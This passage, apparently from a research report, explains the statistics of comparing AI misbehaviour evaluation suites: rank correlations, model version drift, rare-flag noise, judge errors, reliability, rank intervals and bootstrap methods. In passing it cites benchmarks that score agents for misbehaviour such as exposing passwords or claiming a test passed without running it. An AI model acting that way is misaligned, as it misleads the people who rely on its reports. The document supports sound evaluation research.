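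They suggest checking for such changes with a response fingerprint. The auditor saves a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts and later compares them with new answers from the same API. With 500 prompts, they correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The method has to allow for a model giving different answers to the same prompt. It can show only that the model still behaves the same way, not that it is unchanged.

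Comparing scores alone is less sensitive. A 40-item test could distinguish 99.5% of model pairs, but 24 of the 41 pairs it missed were different versions or sizes from the same vendor, the kind of change a silent update might bring. Two catalog names also seemed to lead to the same model, so a panel that included both would have counted that model twice.

The risk grows when suites run months apart, because a general name may by then point to a successor, which can behave very differently. In Affonso's games, cooperation in OpenAI's Mini line fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% with GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% with GPT-5 Mini, about an eightfold decline overall. Affonso's 33-fold figure for OpenAI's decline ends with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller type of model. In Google's Flash line, cooperation rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% with Gemini 3.

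One such change can greatly alter the result of a small comparison. If model H had improved enough between the two suites to come first on suite 2, rho in the eight-model example would have been 0.14 instead of 0.76. The researchers might then have concluded that the suites measure different things, when rho was low because they had tested two different versions of model H.

The best protection against version changes is to run both suites in the same week, using dated version names where the developer offers them. The report should list each model's exact identifier, hosting provider, test dates and settings. If the runs have to be far apart, repeating a small part of suite 1 alongside suite 2 can reveal large changes. If a model's version changed between runs, its two scores belong to different models, and the analyst should rerun the first suite on the new version or leave the model out.

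Sometimes researchers can't rerun a model because its developer has retired it. They can still apply a new judge to saved transcripts, but they can't test the model on new scenarios. A suite released next year will therefore share fewer models with this year's suites, and the shared models will mostly be newer ones and those with downloadable weights. Including a few downloadable models from the start helps, although they may not represent the frontier.

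Many models can also run with more or less reasoning, and there is little evidence on how much this affects misbehavior. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 a safety score of 0.48 and its non-reasoning relative V3.2 a score of 0.52, but warns that one pair is not enough for a general conclusion. In Affonso's games, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its reasoning version 26.5%. Both differences are small, but either could change a rank when the models' scores are close together. Each model should use the same reasoning setting on both suites, and two settings of one model should not count as two independent models.

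Adding GPT-5 Mini to a panel that already includes GPT-4.1 Mini adds a model but not a new developer. GPT-5 Mini can replace the older version in an updated analysis, or it can join the panel if the test shuffles each developer's models as a group. It should not raise the number of models in a power calculation from ten to 11. If the two versions get similar scores on both suites, the new one mostly repeats a result already in the data.

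### Leaving out one model, or one developer

Removing each model in turn, ranking the others again and recalculating the coefficient shows whether one model is responsible for a result. In the eight-model example, where rho is 0.76, no single model accounts for the agreement. Removing B, C, E or H lowers rho to 0.71, and removing A lowers it to 0.75. Removing D or F raises it to 0.79, and removing G raises it to 0.82.

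Five of the eight values fall below 0.786, the threshold for significance with seven models. The threshold for eight models was only 0.738, so even an unchanged rho of 0.76 would fail with seven. Losing significance after dropping a model therefore mostly shows that the original result was close to the threshold. The size of the change in rho is a better measure of a model's influence. The range from 0.71 to 0.82 is not a confidence interval, because any two of the seven-model panels share six models. The confidence interval for the full panel was 0.01 to 0.96.

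In other studies, the check has revealed problems. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) correlated models' size and capability with how much harmful behavior they learned in training. In a test about political questions, removing a large Llama model lowered the correlation with size to 0.12, and removing a weak Qwen model lowered the correlation with capability to 0.10.

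When models are related, removing one at a time can miss how much the result depends on their developer, because the related models stay in the panel. Suppose A, B and C come from one developer, D and E from a second, and F, G and H from a third. Removing all of the first developer's models lowers rho to 0.30, compared with 0.66 for the second and 0.60 for the third. Part of each drop comes from the smaller range of the remaining models, but the result depends much more on the first developer than on any one of its models.

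The suites agree on the order of 20 of the 21 pairs of models from different developers, but only two of the seven pairs from the same developer. With this grouping, they agree about which developers' models behave better but mostly disagree about which of a developer's own models to choose. Because there are only three developers, a permutation test that shuffles them as groups would give a one-sided p-value of 1/6 even if the suites agreed perfectly on their order.

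Linguists have the same difficulty, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) measured the association between two grammatical features and estimated separate correlations for language families and for individual languages. The 95% interval for families was clearly positive, at 0.49 to 0.86. The interval for individual languages was −0.67 to 0.98, so the data gave almost no evidence on whether the association also holds within a family. A panel of eight models is much too small for this analysis, but a report can state in one sentence how many pairs of models share a developer and how many don't.

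## How rare behaviors and few scenarios make a ranking unreliable

A comparison is limited by how reliably each suite ranks its models, as well as by the number of models. When a suite tests for rare misbehavior, a hundred scenarios are often too few to produce a reliable ranking.

### How often a suite reverses two models

Suppose one model misbehaves in 1% of cases and another in 2%, and a suite tests each on 100 scenarios. On average, the judge will flag one transcript from the first model and two from the second, but the counts will vary. The suite will put the models in the right order about 61% of the time, tie them 21% of the time and reverse them 18% of the time.

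Now suppose a second suite measures exactly the same thing with 100 scenarios of its own. The two suites will put the models in the same order only 40% of the time. Because of noise alone, they will give opposite orders 22% of the time, and at least one of them will have a tie in the remaining 38%.

More scenarios help, but slowly. With 500 scenarios per model, a suite gets the order right about 88% of the time. To detect a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power, using the same two-sided 5% test as before, each model needs roughly

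7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

scenarios. For rates of 1% and 2%, that is about 2,300. For 10% and 20% it is only about 200, and for 0.1% and 0.2% it is about 23,500. In all three cases the better model would end up with 20 to 24 flags, so the number of flags says more about what a suite can distinguish than the number of scenarios does. In the eight-model example, no model has more than 14 flags on either suite.

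The formula treats the two models' results as independent, but suites usually give every model the same scenarios. If both models tend to misbehave on the same scenarios, comparing them scenario by scenario removes some of the noise. In the best case, where the first model misbehaves only on scenarios where the second also does, about 780 scenarios would be enough.

Small tests of ability also misorder models. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) looked for the smallest accuracy gap at which a small selection of questions ranks two models in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, no selection method reached 80% for models 3.5 points apart. Distinguishing similar models often took as many as 250 questions, and at that size random selection worked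 about as well as the more elaborate methods.

Yauney and colleagues also point out that a high tau can hide this problem. Their models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro ranged from 10% to 59%, which put many pairs far enough apart that even a short test could order them. Among similar-sized models, 51% of the pairs were too close to order reliably with 25 questions.

### When a model has no flags

A model with no flags in n scenarios could still have a true flag rate well above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean scenarios is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which makes 3/n an upper 95% limit on the true rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

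With the 111 seeds in Petri's first release, a model that never showed some behavior could still have a true rate of up to 2.7%. Counting all 555 transcripts as independent would lower the limit to about 0.5%, but the five runs of each seed share a scenario, so the right limit is probably in between. In the eight-model example, B has no flags in suite 2's 100 scenarios, so its limit is 3%, which is higher than the observed rates of C and A, the second- and third-place models.

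The limit has to be higher when several models have no flags, because there are more chances for one model's true rate to exceed it. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study how common a species or mutation could be if a sample has missed it, and the same mathematics applies here. With M models, n scenarios and an error rate of α, a simple limit that covers every model with no flags is ln(M/α)/n. For eight models, 100 scenarios and an α of 0.05, this is 5.1%. M has to include the whole panel even if only three models have no flags. Colombi and colleagues warn that counting only the observed zeros makes the limit too low, because that count depends on the data.

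### Why real noise exceeds binomial noise

These figures all assume binomial noise, the variation in a count of independent events. The assumption holds even if scenarios differ in difficulty, as long as each is drawn independently from the same pool and each model faces it once. Real suites often violate the assumption in other ways.

Similar scenarios add less information than independent ones, because a model that misbehaves in one version of a task will probably misbehave in the next. The formula that Kohli used for related judges applies here too. If scenarios come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent scenarios is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With DecepEval's ten variants of each basic task, a correlation of 0.3 would make its 550 long-horizon tasks equivalent to about 150 independent ones.

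Scenarios can be related even when nobody wrote them as variants. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, found that models' results on different questions in the same benchmark were more alike than chance would produce. Similar wording explained some of this, but they thought the models' shared weaknesses were the more likely cause. When they weighted the questions differently to allow for the similarity, some models moved by as many as five places in a ranking of 14. Those models are now old, but there is no obvious reason newer ones would be free of shared weaknesses.

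Running each scenario several times also creates groups of related results. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes testing as drawing a scenario, which has its own probability of success for a given model, and then running the model on it one or more times. Extra runs give a better estimate of that probability, but they don't add scenarios. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the intraclass correlation, the r in the formula above, to measure how consistent repeated runs are. If r were 0.5 for Petri's five runs of each seed, the 555 transcripts would be equivalent to 185 independent ones.

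Single runs can still be unstable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by three models at the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output most predictable. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identically configured runs of one coding agent on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16.

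These repeats reuse the same tasks, so they show only part of the uncertainty about new ones. For the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, binomial noise can reach 2.2 points, more than the 1.5-point minimum that Bjarnason and colleagues give for repeated runs. An error bar based only on reruns can therefore be too narrow for a claim about new tasks.

A ranking can stay stable even when individual results vary between runs. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) had ten inexpensive models search for 95 known software vulnerabilities, with four identical passes per model. In 62% of the cases where a model found a vulnerability at least once, it missed it in another pass. But *HoF-Bench* also ran the whole test with and without a written briefing on the code, and the two rankings differ by only three swaps of neighboring models (rho = 0.96). With the briefing, the best model found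 65 vulnerabilities and the worst found 38, so most of the models were far enough apart that the noise didn't affect their order. On suites where every model scores between 0% and 3%, noise can change the ranking much more easily.

Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, tested for overdispersion, which means that repeated results vary more than binomial noise allows. They used a Rasch model, which calculates the chance of success from each agent's ability and each task's difficulty. They then let that chance vary, with one extra parameter for how much. The extended model fitted the data markedly better, both for a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and for tasks that require software tools (Toolathlon).

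The agents' ranking was nearly unchanged, with a rho of at least 0.995, but the standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. An analyst who assumes binomial noise may therefore publish much the same ranking but be too confident that one agent beats the next. Both benchmarks measure ability, and the same test would be useful for rare misbehavior. HoF-Bench doesn't provide independent confirmation, because Buran and Čadek also co-wrote it.

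### What judge errors do to rare counts

Judge errors matter more when misbehavior is rare, because there are so many innocent transcripts to flag by mistake. Suppose a judge misses 10% of real misbehavior and wrongly flags 2% of innocent transcripts. Models with true rates of 1% and 2% will then have flag rates of 2.9% and 3.8%. More than two-thirds of the first model's flags will be false, and distinguishing the models will take about 6,500 scenarios, instead of 2,300 with a perfect judge.

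The problem is worse if the judge's false-positive rate differs between models. If it wrongly flags 3% of the first model's transcripts that don't contain the behavior but 2% of the second's, the first model's flag rate rises to 3.9% and the order reverses. Adding scenarios would make the wrong order look more certain.

A judge's overall agreement with human reviewers can hide its errors on rare outcomes. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a panel of three AI judges with human annotators who passed or failed agents' responses. The judges agreed with the humans 81.0% of the time, exactly as often as the humans agreed with each other. But the humans passed only 16.7% of the responses, so a judge that failed everything would have agreed with them 83.3% of the time. When the AI judges passed a response, the humans agreed only 44.7% of the time. In a misbehavior suite, the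 rare outcome is usually a flag rather than a pass, so a judge could have high overall agreement even if most of its flags were wrong. The share of flags that human reviewers confirm is therefore a more useful figure to publish.

### Building rank intervals

A rank interval gives the range of ranks a model could hold given the noise in the scores. One way to build it is to test the model against every other model on the panel. Its best possible rank is one plus the number of significantly better models, and its worst is the panel size minus the number of significantly worse models. In a panel of eight, a model that is significantly worse than two others and significantly better than one has an interval of 3 to 7.

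Each interval requires many tests, so the thresholds need a correction. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses Holm's method. With k tests and an error rate of α, the smallest p-value has to be below α/k, the next below α/(k − 1), and so on until a p-value misses its threshold. This is a little less strict than the Bonferroni correction.

Comparing two models on a rare behavior also requires a test suited to small counts. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) develops one for opinion polls that works even when a party has very little support. If two parties were equally popular, each of their combined supporters would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. The same calculation is a good approximation for flags when misbehavior is rare. On suite 1, A and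 H have 15 flags between them, and 14 belong to H. A fair coin would give 14 or more heads in 15 tosses only 0.05% of the time, so A is significantly better than H.

Applying this to all 28 pairs on suite 1 gives the following 95% intervals.

| Model | Flags on suite 1 | Interval for one model | Interval for all models at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1–6 | 1–7 |
| B | 2 | 1–7 | 1–8 |
| C, D, E, F | 3 to 8 | 1–8 | 1–8 |
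| G | 11 | 2–8 | 1–8 |
| H | 14 | 3–8 | 2–8 |

The intervals in the third column have marginal coverage, which suits someone who chose a model before seeing the ranking, such as a company that already uses A. The intervals in the last column have simultaneous coverage, meaning there is a 95% chance that all eight are right, so they still hold for someone who picks a model after seeing the ranking.

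Suite 2 has fewer flags and separates the models even less well. Only B and F differ significantly in the marginal version, and no pair does in the simultaneous version, so every model could have any rank. The two suites can still have a significant rho of 0.76, even though neither gives much information about any single model's rank, because a rank correlation combines weak evidence from all 28 pairs, while each pairwise test has to pass a strict threshold on its own.

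A company choosing a model may care more about which models could be the best. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software that finds every model the data can't exclude from the top places. On suite 1, every model except H could be first, and all eight could be in the top three.

The polling test matters because the more common methods rely on approximations that work badly for small probabilities. In the 2019 Australian Election Survey, Bazylik and colleagues' interval for the Green Party's rank in Greater Melbourne contained only fourth place, while intervals based on the bootstrap, which resamples the data, ran from third to seventh. Their method doesn't always give the narrower interval, but it reached the stated coverage in all their simulations, while the bootstrap sometimes fell short when samples were small.

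### Which unit to count

A rank interval also depends on what the analyst counts as a separate observation. Neuhof and Benjamini reanalyzed the results of 15 models on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. The data covered 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of each prompt, or 570,000 answers per model.

The ranking looked almost certain when every answer counted as a separate observation. When the subjects were the observations instead, the average scores stayed the same, but the intervals overlapped and three models could have ranked fourth. The first analysis applies only to the exact questions and wordings in the test, while the second allows for the possibility that new subjects would favor different models. In a misbehavior suite, the equivalent of a subject might be a seed or a type of misbehavior, and either is usually a safer unit of observation than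 the transcript.

With enough data, a test can separate two models even when the difference between them is too small to matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted only differences of more than two percentage points, even the analysis of individual answers gave overlapping intervals. A company that would ignore a one-point difference in misbehavior could set such a margin before running the tests.

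### TraceDance's three groups

TraceDance shows what a ranking looks like when misbehavior is common and data are plentiful. It searches records of AI agents at work for moments when an agent did something undesirable, such as exposing a password or claiming that a test had passed without running it. It then gives the tested model everything up to that moment and grades its next step. Min and colleagues built 107 benchmarks with about 4,100 such moments. Failures are frequent because each test starts where another agent went wrong, and nine frontier models passed 26.7% of the time on average.

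The rank intervals come from resampling the 107 benchmarks 5,000 times and ranking the models again each time. The last column below multiplies each model's failure rate by the share of its failures that showed the undesirable behavior. This gives only a rough misbehavior rate, because the two figures may weight the benchmarks differently.

| Model | Pass rate | 95% rank interval | Failures showing the behavior | Rough misbehavior rate |
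|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.5% | 1 | 32.7% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.3% | 2–4 | 38.5% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.6% | 2–5 | 39.2% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.5% | 2–5 | 34.8% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.2% | 2–5 | 29.8% | 22% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 23.5% | 6–9 | 42.5% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 23.3% | 6–9 | 39.5% | 30% |
| Kimi-K3 | 23.3% | 6–9 | 46.8% | 36% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 22.9% | 6–9 | 38.9% | 30% |

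The models fall into three groups, with one model in the top group and four in each of the others. Differences between neighbors within a group are not significant. Bazylik and colleagues found that an older method of resampling and re-ranking performs poorly when the items are nearly tied, as the bottom four models are here, but the pairwise method gives almost the same answer. If every difference between groups counts as significant, Claude Opus 4.8 ranks first, the next four models have rank intervals of 2 to 5, and the last four have rank intervals of 6 to 9.

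The boundary between the second and third groups is less secure than the one below first place. Comparing all nine models with one another takes 72 one-sided tests, and the strictest threshold under Holm's method is 0.0007. Claude Opus 4.8 leads the second model by 4.2 points (interval 1.7 to 6.6), with a p-value of about 0.0004, which passes. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro by 3.7 points (0.9 to 6.4), with a p-value of about 0.004, which fails. This gap is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the division into three groups suggests.

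These groups limit what a comparison with another suite could show. Of the 36 pairs of models, 12 are within a group, and the order within those pairs is mostly noise. If a second suite found the same groups but reversed the order within the second and third, tau would be only 0.33 and rho 0.67, although the suites would agree on every difference that TraceDance's data support.

The ranking also depends on what counts as a failure. On average, 57.0% of failed responses avoided the undesirable behavior but didn't handle the situation well enough to pass. GPT-5.6 Sol is fifth by pass rate but roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8 by misbehavior rate. Someone comparing TraceDance with a suite that counts only misbehavior should probably use the misbehavior rate, which would need its own rank intervals.

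### Reliability

Rank intervals deal with one model at a time. To predict how noise will affect a correlation between suites, it is more useful to have one number for the whole panel. A suite's reliability is the correlation expected between its scores and those from a fresh, equally long set of similar scenarios. If T is the variance of the models' true rates and E is the variance that noise adds to the scores,

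reliability = T / (T + E)

A reliability of 1 means that there is no noise, and a reliability of 0 means that the scores are all noise.

Running a second full set of scenarios is expensive, so researchers often estimate reliability by splitting the existing set in half. They score every model on each half and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. This is the split-half correlation. It is too low for the full suite, because each half has only half the scenarios and therefore twice the noise variance. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this. If r is the correlation between the halves,

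reliability of the full suite = 2r / (1 + r)

A split-half correlation of 0.33 gives a reliability of 0.5 for the full suite. More generally, making a suite k times as long changes its reliability from r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 takes four times as many scenarios, and raising it to 0.9 takes nine times as many.

When scenarios are split in half to estimate reliability, related scenarios have to stay in the same half. If five variants of a task went into one half and five into the other, the halves would agree partly because they contained the same task, and the estimate would be too high. Repeated runs of one seed have to stay together for the same reason.

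As a behavior becomes rarer, the noise shrinks more slowly than the differences between models, so the ranking becomes less reliable. The next table assumes that the standard deviation of the models' true rates is half the average rate and that the only noise is binomial.

| Average rate | Reliability with 100 scenarios | Scenarios for a reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.74 | 315 |
| 5% | 0.57 | 675 |
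| 2% | 0.34 | 1,755 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 3,555 |

Restriction of range also affects reliability. A panel of similar models has a smaller T, so a reliability estimate from a wide panel can't be applied directly to five frontier models.

### How noise lowers the correlation between suites

Noise in either suite pulls the correlation between them toward zero, which statisticians call attenuation. If the noise in one suite is unrelated to the noise in the other,

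observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

The true correlation is the correlation the suites would have with unlimited scenarios. If it is 0.8 and both suites have a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. At that reliability, even two suites that measured exactly the same thing would have an expected correlation of 0.5. The formula is for ordinary correlations, but it is also a reasonable guide for rho.

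Attenuation also reduces power, because a weaker correlation takes more models to detect. In this table, the true correlation is always 0.8 and the two suites have the same reliability.

| Reliability of each suite | Expected correlation | Models for 80% power | Power with 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 12 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 15 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 26 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 51 | 0.19 |
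| 0.3 | 0.24 | 138 | 0.10 |

A study that compares ten models on two suites, each with a reliability of 0.5, would miss a strong relation about four times out of five. It would need 41 more frontier models, which is impossible, but making both suites four times as long would raise their reliabilities to 0.8 and reduce the total number of models needed to 20.

The formula doesn't account for errors that both suites share, such as a judge's bias against one developer's models. Shared errors can raise the correlation between the suites. Split-half reliability won't reveal such a bias, because the bias affects both halves and makes the suite look more reliable than it is.

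### Why dividing the noise back out is unstable

Correcting an observed correlation for attenuation is unreliable with a small panel because the reliabilities used in the correction are very uncertain. The correction estimates the true correlation by dividing the observed one by √(reliability 1 × reliability 2). With an observed correlation of 0.4 and two reliabilities of 0.5, this gives 0.8.

Suppose a suite's reliability of 0.5 comes from a split-half correlation of 0.33 across ten models. The 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly −0.4, which means no meaningful reliability, to 0.8, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.89. If both suites had reliabilities of 0.89, an observed correlation of 0.4 between them would be corrected to 0.45. If both had reliabilities of 0.3, it would be corrected to 1.33, which is impossible. Averaging over many random splits removes the luck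 of a single split, but it still uses the same ten models.

The correction also magnifies the error in the observed correlation. With ten models, a rho of 0.4 has a confidence interval of about −0.33 to 0.83. Dividing both ends by 0.5 gives −0.67 to 1.66, even if the reliabilities are known exactly. The correction can't make a non-significant correlation significant, because it scales the estimate and the interval by the same factor.

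This correction can easily go wrong, as it does in the eight-model example. The flag counts on suite 1 have a variance of 20.5 across the models, and binomial noise would contribute about 5.7 of that, so the reliability is about 0.72. The same calculation gives 0.60 for suite 2. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of counts is 0.71, and dividing it by √(0.72 × 0.60) gives 1.07, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

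A corrected correlation above 1 may mean that the observed correlation was high by chance or that the reliability estimates were too low, so it doesn't show that the suites measure the same thing. Calculating the noise from the scenario results, as here, is better than correlating two halves across a few models, but the spread between models is still estimated from only eight. If the counts were roughly normal, the 95% interval for reliability would be about 0.36 to 0.93 for suite 1 and 0.09 to 0.90 for suite 2. Overdispersion would lower both reliability estimates and push the corrected correlation further above 1.

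The correction is safest when it changes little, as in the persuasion study by Dementaviciute and colleagues, where the small increase in average rho implies fairly high reliabilities. When the reliabilities are low or uncertain, it is better to report the observed correlation with both reliabilities and their intervals. Readers who see a rho of 0.4 and reliabilities near 0.5 can tell that the suites might agree much better than they appear to, without relying on a corrected value that could easily have been 0.5 or 1.3.

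## Bootstrap intervals over scenarios, over models, and over both

A company choosing among eight models needs a different interval from a regulator thinking about next year's models, and the bootstrap can produce either. An analyst draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then recalculates the coefficient and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results, and its meaning depends on whether the analyst resampled scenarios, models, or both.

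### Three ways to resample

Deutsch and colleagues described three versions of the bootstrap for a study in which an automatic metric and human judges scored the same summaries of the same documents. Two test suites usually have different scenarios, so scenarios must be resampled separately for each suite, but each model's results on the two suites should stay together.

To resample scenarios:

1. Draw as many scenarios from suite 1 as it contains, with replacement, and use the same draw for every model.
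2. Do the same for suite 2, independently of the first draw.
3. Recalculate every model's score on each suite, rank the models and calculate the coefficient.

To resample models:

1. Draw as many models as the panel contains, with replacement, and keep each model's two original scores together.
2. Rank the drawn models, treating copies of the same model as ties, and calculate the coefficient.

To resample both:

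1. Draw the models, then draw each suite's scenarios separately.
2. Calculate the drawn models' scores on the drawn scenarios, rank the models and calculate the coefficient.

In each case, repeat the steps perhaps 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Resampling scenarios gives an interval for the same models on new scenarios. Resampling models gives an interval for new models on the same scenarios, and resampling both gives one for new models on new scenarios. All three assume that the new models or scenarios come from the same population as the old ones, which is doubtful for models released a year later.

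*RankShift* (2026), a comparison of 16 models that convert document pages into text, follows the same rule, resampling pages once when two conditions share them and separately when they don't. In its least stable comparison, two ways of scoring the models put 35.8% of model pairs in opposite order, and resampling the pages gives an interval of 30.0% to 39.2%. This interval is fairly narrow, but it applies only to these 16 models. For new models, Bonett and Wright's formula gives an interval of roughly 21% to 54%.

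The suites can have different numbers of scenarios, and lengthening just one can narrow the intervals. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, had human ratings for only 100 documents but could run the automatic metrics on all 11,490. Using all of them narrowed the intervals from resampling documents by an average of 51% on one dataset and 16% on another. The extra documents couldn't remove the uncertainty from the human ratings, since rankings from two random draws of rated documents agreed with a tau of at most about 0.85.

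### Scenarios and models that belong together

The bootstrap treats the items it resamples as independent, so scenarios built from one template should enter or leave a resample together. For DecepEval's long-horizon tasks, an analyst would draw 55 basic tasks with replacement and include all ten variants of a task each time it was drawn. For Petri, the analyst would resample seeds and keep all of each seed's transcripts and judges' scores with it.

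*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by AI models, has 1,200 pairwise comparisons in 200 groups of six. The comparisons in each group share the same background literature. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons made the models' intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the order of the models was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

The intervals widened only slightly because results within a group were weakly correlated. By the formula for related scenarios, that widening implies a correlation of about 0.05 to 0.12. If results across DecepEval's ten variants had a correlation of 0.3, resampling whole tasks would make the intervals nearly twice as wide.

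Related models also need to be resampled as a group. If a panel has three models from each of four developers, the analyst can draw four developers with replacement and take all of their models. But four developers allow only 35 different resamples, which is too few for a useful interval. Resampling the 12 models separately would produce smoother results, but it assumes the models are unrelated.

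### How often the intervals contained new results

Deutsch and colleagues tested the three versions on the same three datasets as the Fisher intervals. These datasets covered 16, 25 and 58 summarization systems, with 48 to 100 documents each. For each dataset, they again split the systems and documents randomly in half 1,000 times and checked whether an interval from one half contained the correlation in the other.

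| What they resampled | Halves of 8 systems | Halves of about 12 | Halves of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 70% | 68% | 58% |
| Systems only | 81% | 80% | 76% |
| Both | 98% | 94% | 82% |

Resampling only documents did worst because the other half contained different systems, and an interval for one set of systems isn't meant to cover another. The low figures result from using it that way. They also suggest that, in these data, the choice of systems mattered more than the choice of documents.

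Deutsch and colleagues recommend resampling both, because its coverage came closest to 95%. But as with the Fisher intervals, about 83% is a fairer target. By that standard, resampling systems alone was nearly right for the two smaller sizes, and resampling both gave intervals that were too wide.

A likely reason is that resampling both counts some of the noise twice. If a model had an unlucky run on suite 1, that bad luck is part of its score in every resample that includes it. Resampling models therefore accounts for noise that affects each model separately. It does not account for luck that several models share, such as a set of scenarios that happens to suit one developer's models.

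The datasets had 16 to 58 systems, but each was split in half, so the intervals for the smallest dataset were computed from only eight systems, as in the eight-model example. Most panels of eight frontier models would still be a harder test. The summaries had graded scores, while a suite that counts rare flags produces many ties and zeros. The test also used the Pearson correlation of the scores, which keeps information that is lost when scores are converted to ranks. And both halves came from the same collection of systems, whereas next year's models may differ from this year's in ways that resampling can't reproduce.

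The summarization systems also varied widely in quality. Deutsch and colleagues (2022) looked separately at pairs of systems with similar scores. On one dataset, the tau between human ratings and the BERTScore metric was 0.77 for all pairs but 0.42 for the closest fifth. An interval from a panel of widely varying systems can therefore have good coverage for another such panel but greatly overstate agreement among five similar finalists.

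The intervals were often wide even with more systems. Deutsch and colleagues (2021) resampled both systems and documents for ROUGE-2, a common metric based on overlapping pairs of words. The interval for its tau with human ratings was 0.49 to 0.74 with 58 systems and −0.09 to 0.84 with 16. They calculated that, under the second interval, ROUGE-2's ordering could differ from the human ordering for 9% to 54% of pairs of systems.

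### What goes wrong with five models

Bootstrapping over five models can produce only 126 different resamples, however many draws are run. A resample contains 3.4 different models on average, and fewer than 4% of resamples contain all five. The rest include at least one model more than once, and its copies tie in the rankings. With eight models, there are 6,435 different resamples, and a draw contains 5.3 different models on average.

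About 10% of resamples from a panel of five contain just two different models. Rho and tau-b must then be either 1 or −1, because the suites rank those two models in either the same order or opposite orders. Suppose the full panel has a tau of 0.4, so the suites order three of the ten pairs differently. At least 2.9% of resamples then have a coefficient of −1, and at least 6.7% have a coefficient of 1. Both shares exceed 2.5%, so the 95% interval runs from −1 to 1, the full range.

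Perfect agreement makes the bootstrap interval over models too narrow. If the suites rank all five models identically, they also agree in every resample that contains at least two different models, so rho and tau-b are always 1 and both ends of the interval are 1. The permutation test gives this result a two-sided p-value of 0.017, which is good evidence against chance but doesn't prove that the suites would rank all other models identically.

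When a resample includes the same model twice, tau-a counts the two copies as a tied pair and keeps that pair in the denominator. Its average over all resamples is therefore the original value multiplied by (1 − 1/n), where n is the number of models. In the eight-model example, this lowers tau-a from 0.57 to 0.50, even though the suites have not changed. Tau-b mostly avoids this by leaving tied pairs out of the denominator.

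### Behaviors that never appear

Resampling scenarios has a similar problem when a model has no flags, because every resample also has none. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026) gives a clear example because it uses simple programs whose true success rates can be calculated. One program carried out eight operations in random order. In one condition, four specific operations had to come before the other four, which happens by chance one time in 70.

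Anand and colleagues studied a program whose true success rate was 1.43%. It failed all 256 attempts, which had about a 2.5% chance of happening. Resampling 256 failures can only produce 256 failures, so the bootstrap interval ran from 0% to 0% and missed the true rate. The Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that still works with zero successes, reached 1.48% and included it. They also averaged the program's success over four conditions. In their sample it always succeeded in one condition and never in the other three, so the average was 25% and the interval ran from 25.00% to 25.00%, missing the true average of 25.37%.

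In the eight-model example, B has no flags on suite 2, so it is first or tied for first on that suite in every resample. The interval for the correlation therefore doesn't account for the possibility that B's true rank is third or fourth, which the rule of three allows.

The interval becomes almost meaningless if a suite has only one flag. Suppose suite 2 had flagged a single transcript, from H. That transcript's scenario would be missing from 37% of the resamples, leaving all eight models tied and the coefficient undefined. In the other 63%, H would be last and the rest would be tied, so with suite 1's ranking held fixed, tau-b would be 0.50 in all of them. If the software silently dropped the undefined values, it would report an interval of 0.50 to 0.50.

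One remedy is to simulate flags from plausible underlying rates instead of resampling the transcripts. For a model with x flags in n scenarios, the analyst can draw a rate from a beta distribution with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½, then simulate n new scenarios at that rate. B's simulated rate would then range up to about 2.5%. The simple version assumes that both the models and the scenarios are independent, so it ignores any tendency for models to misbehave on the same scenarios. If the scenarios are clustered, n should be the equivalent number of independent scenarios, which is smaller.

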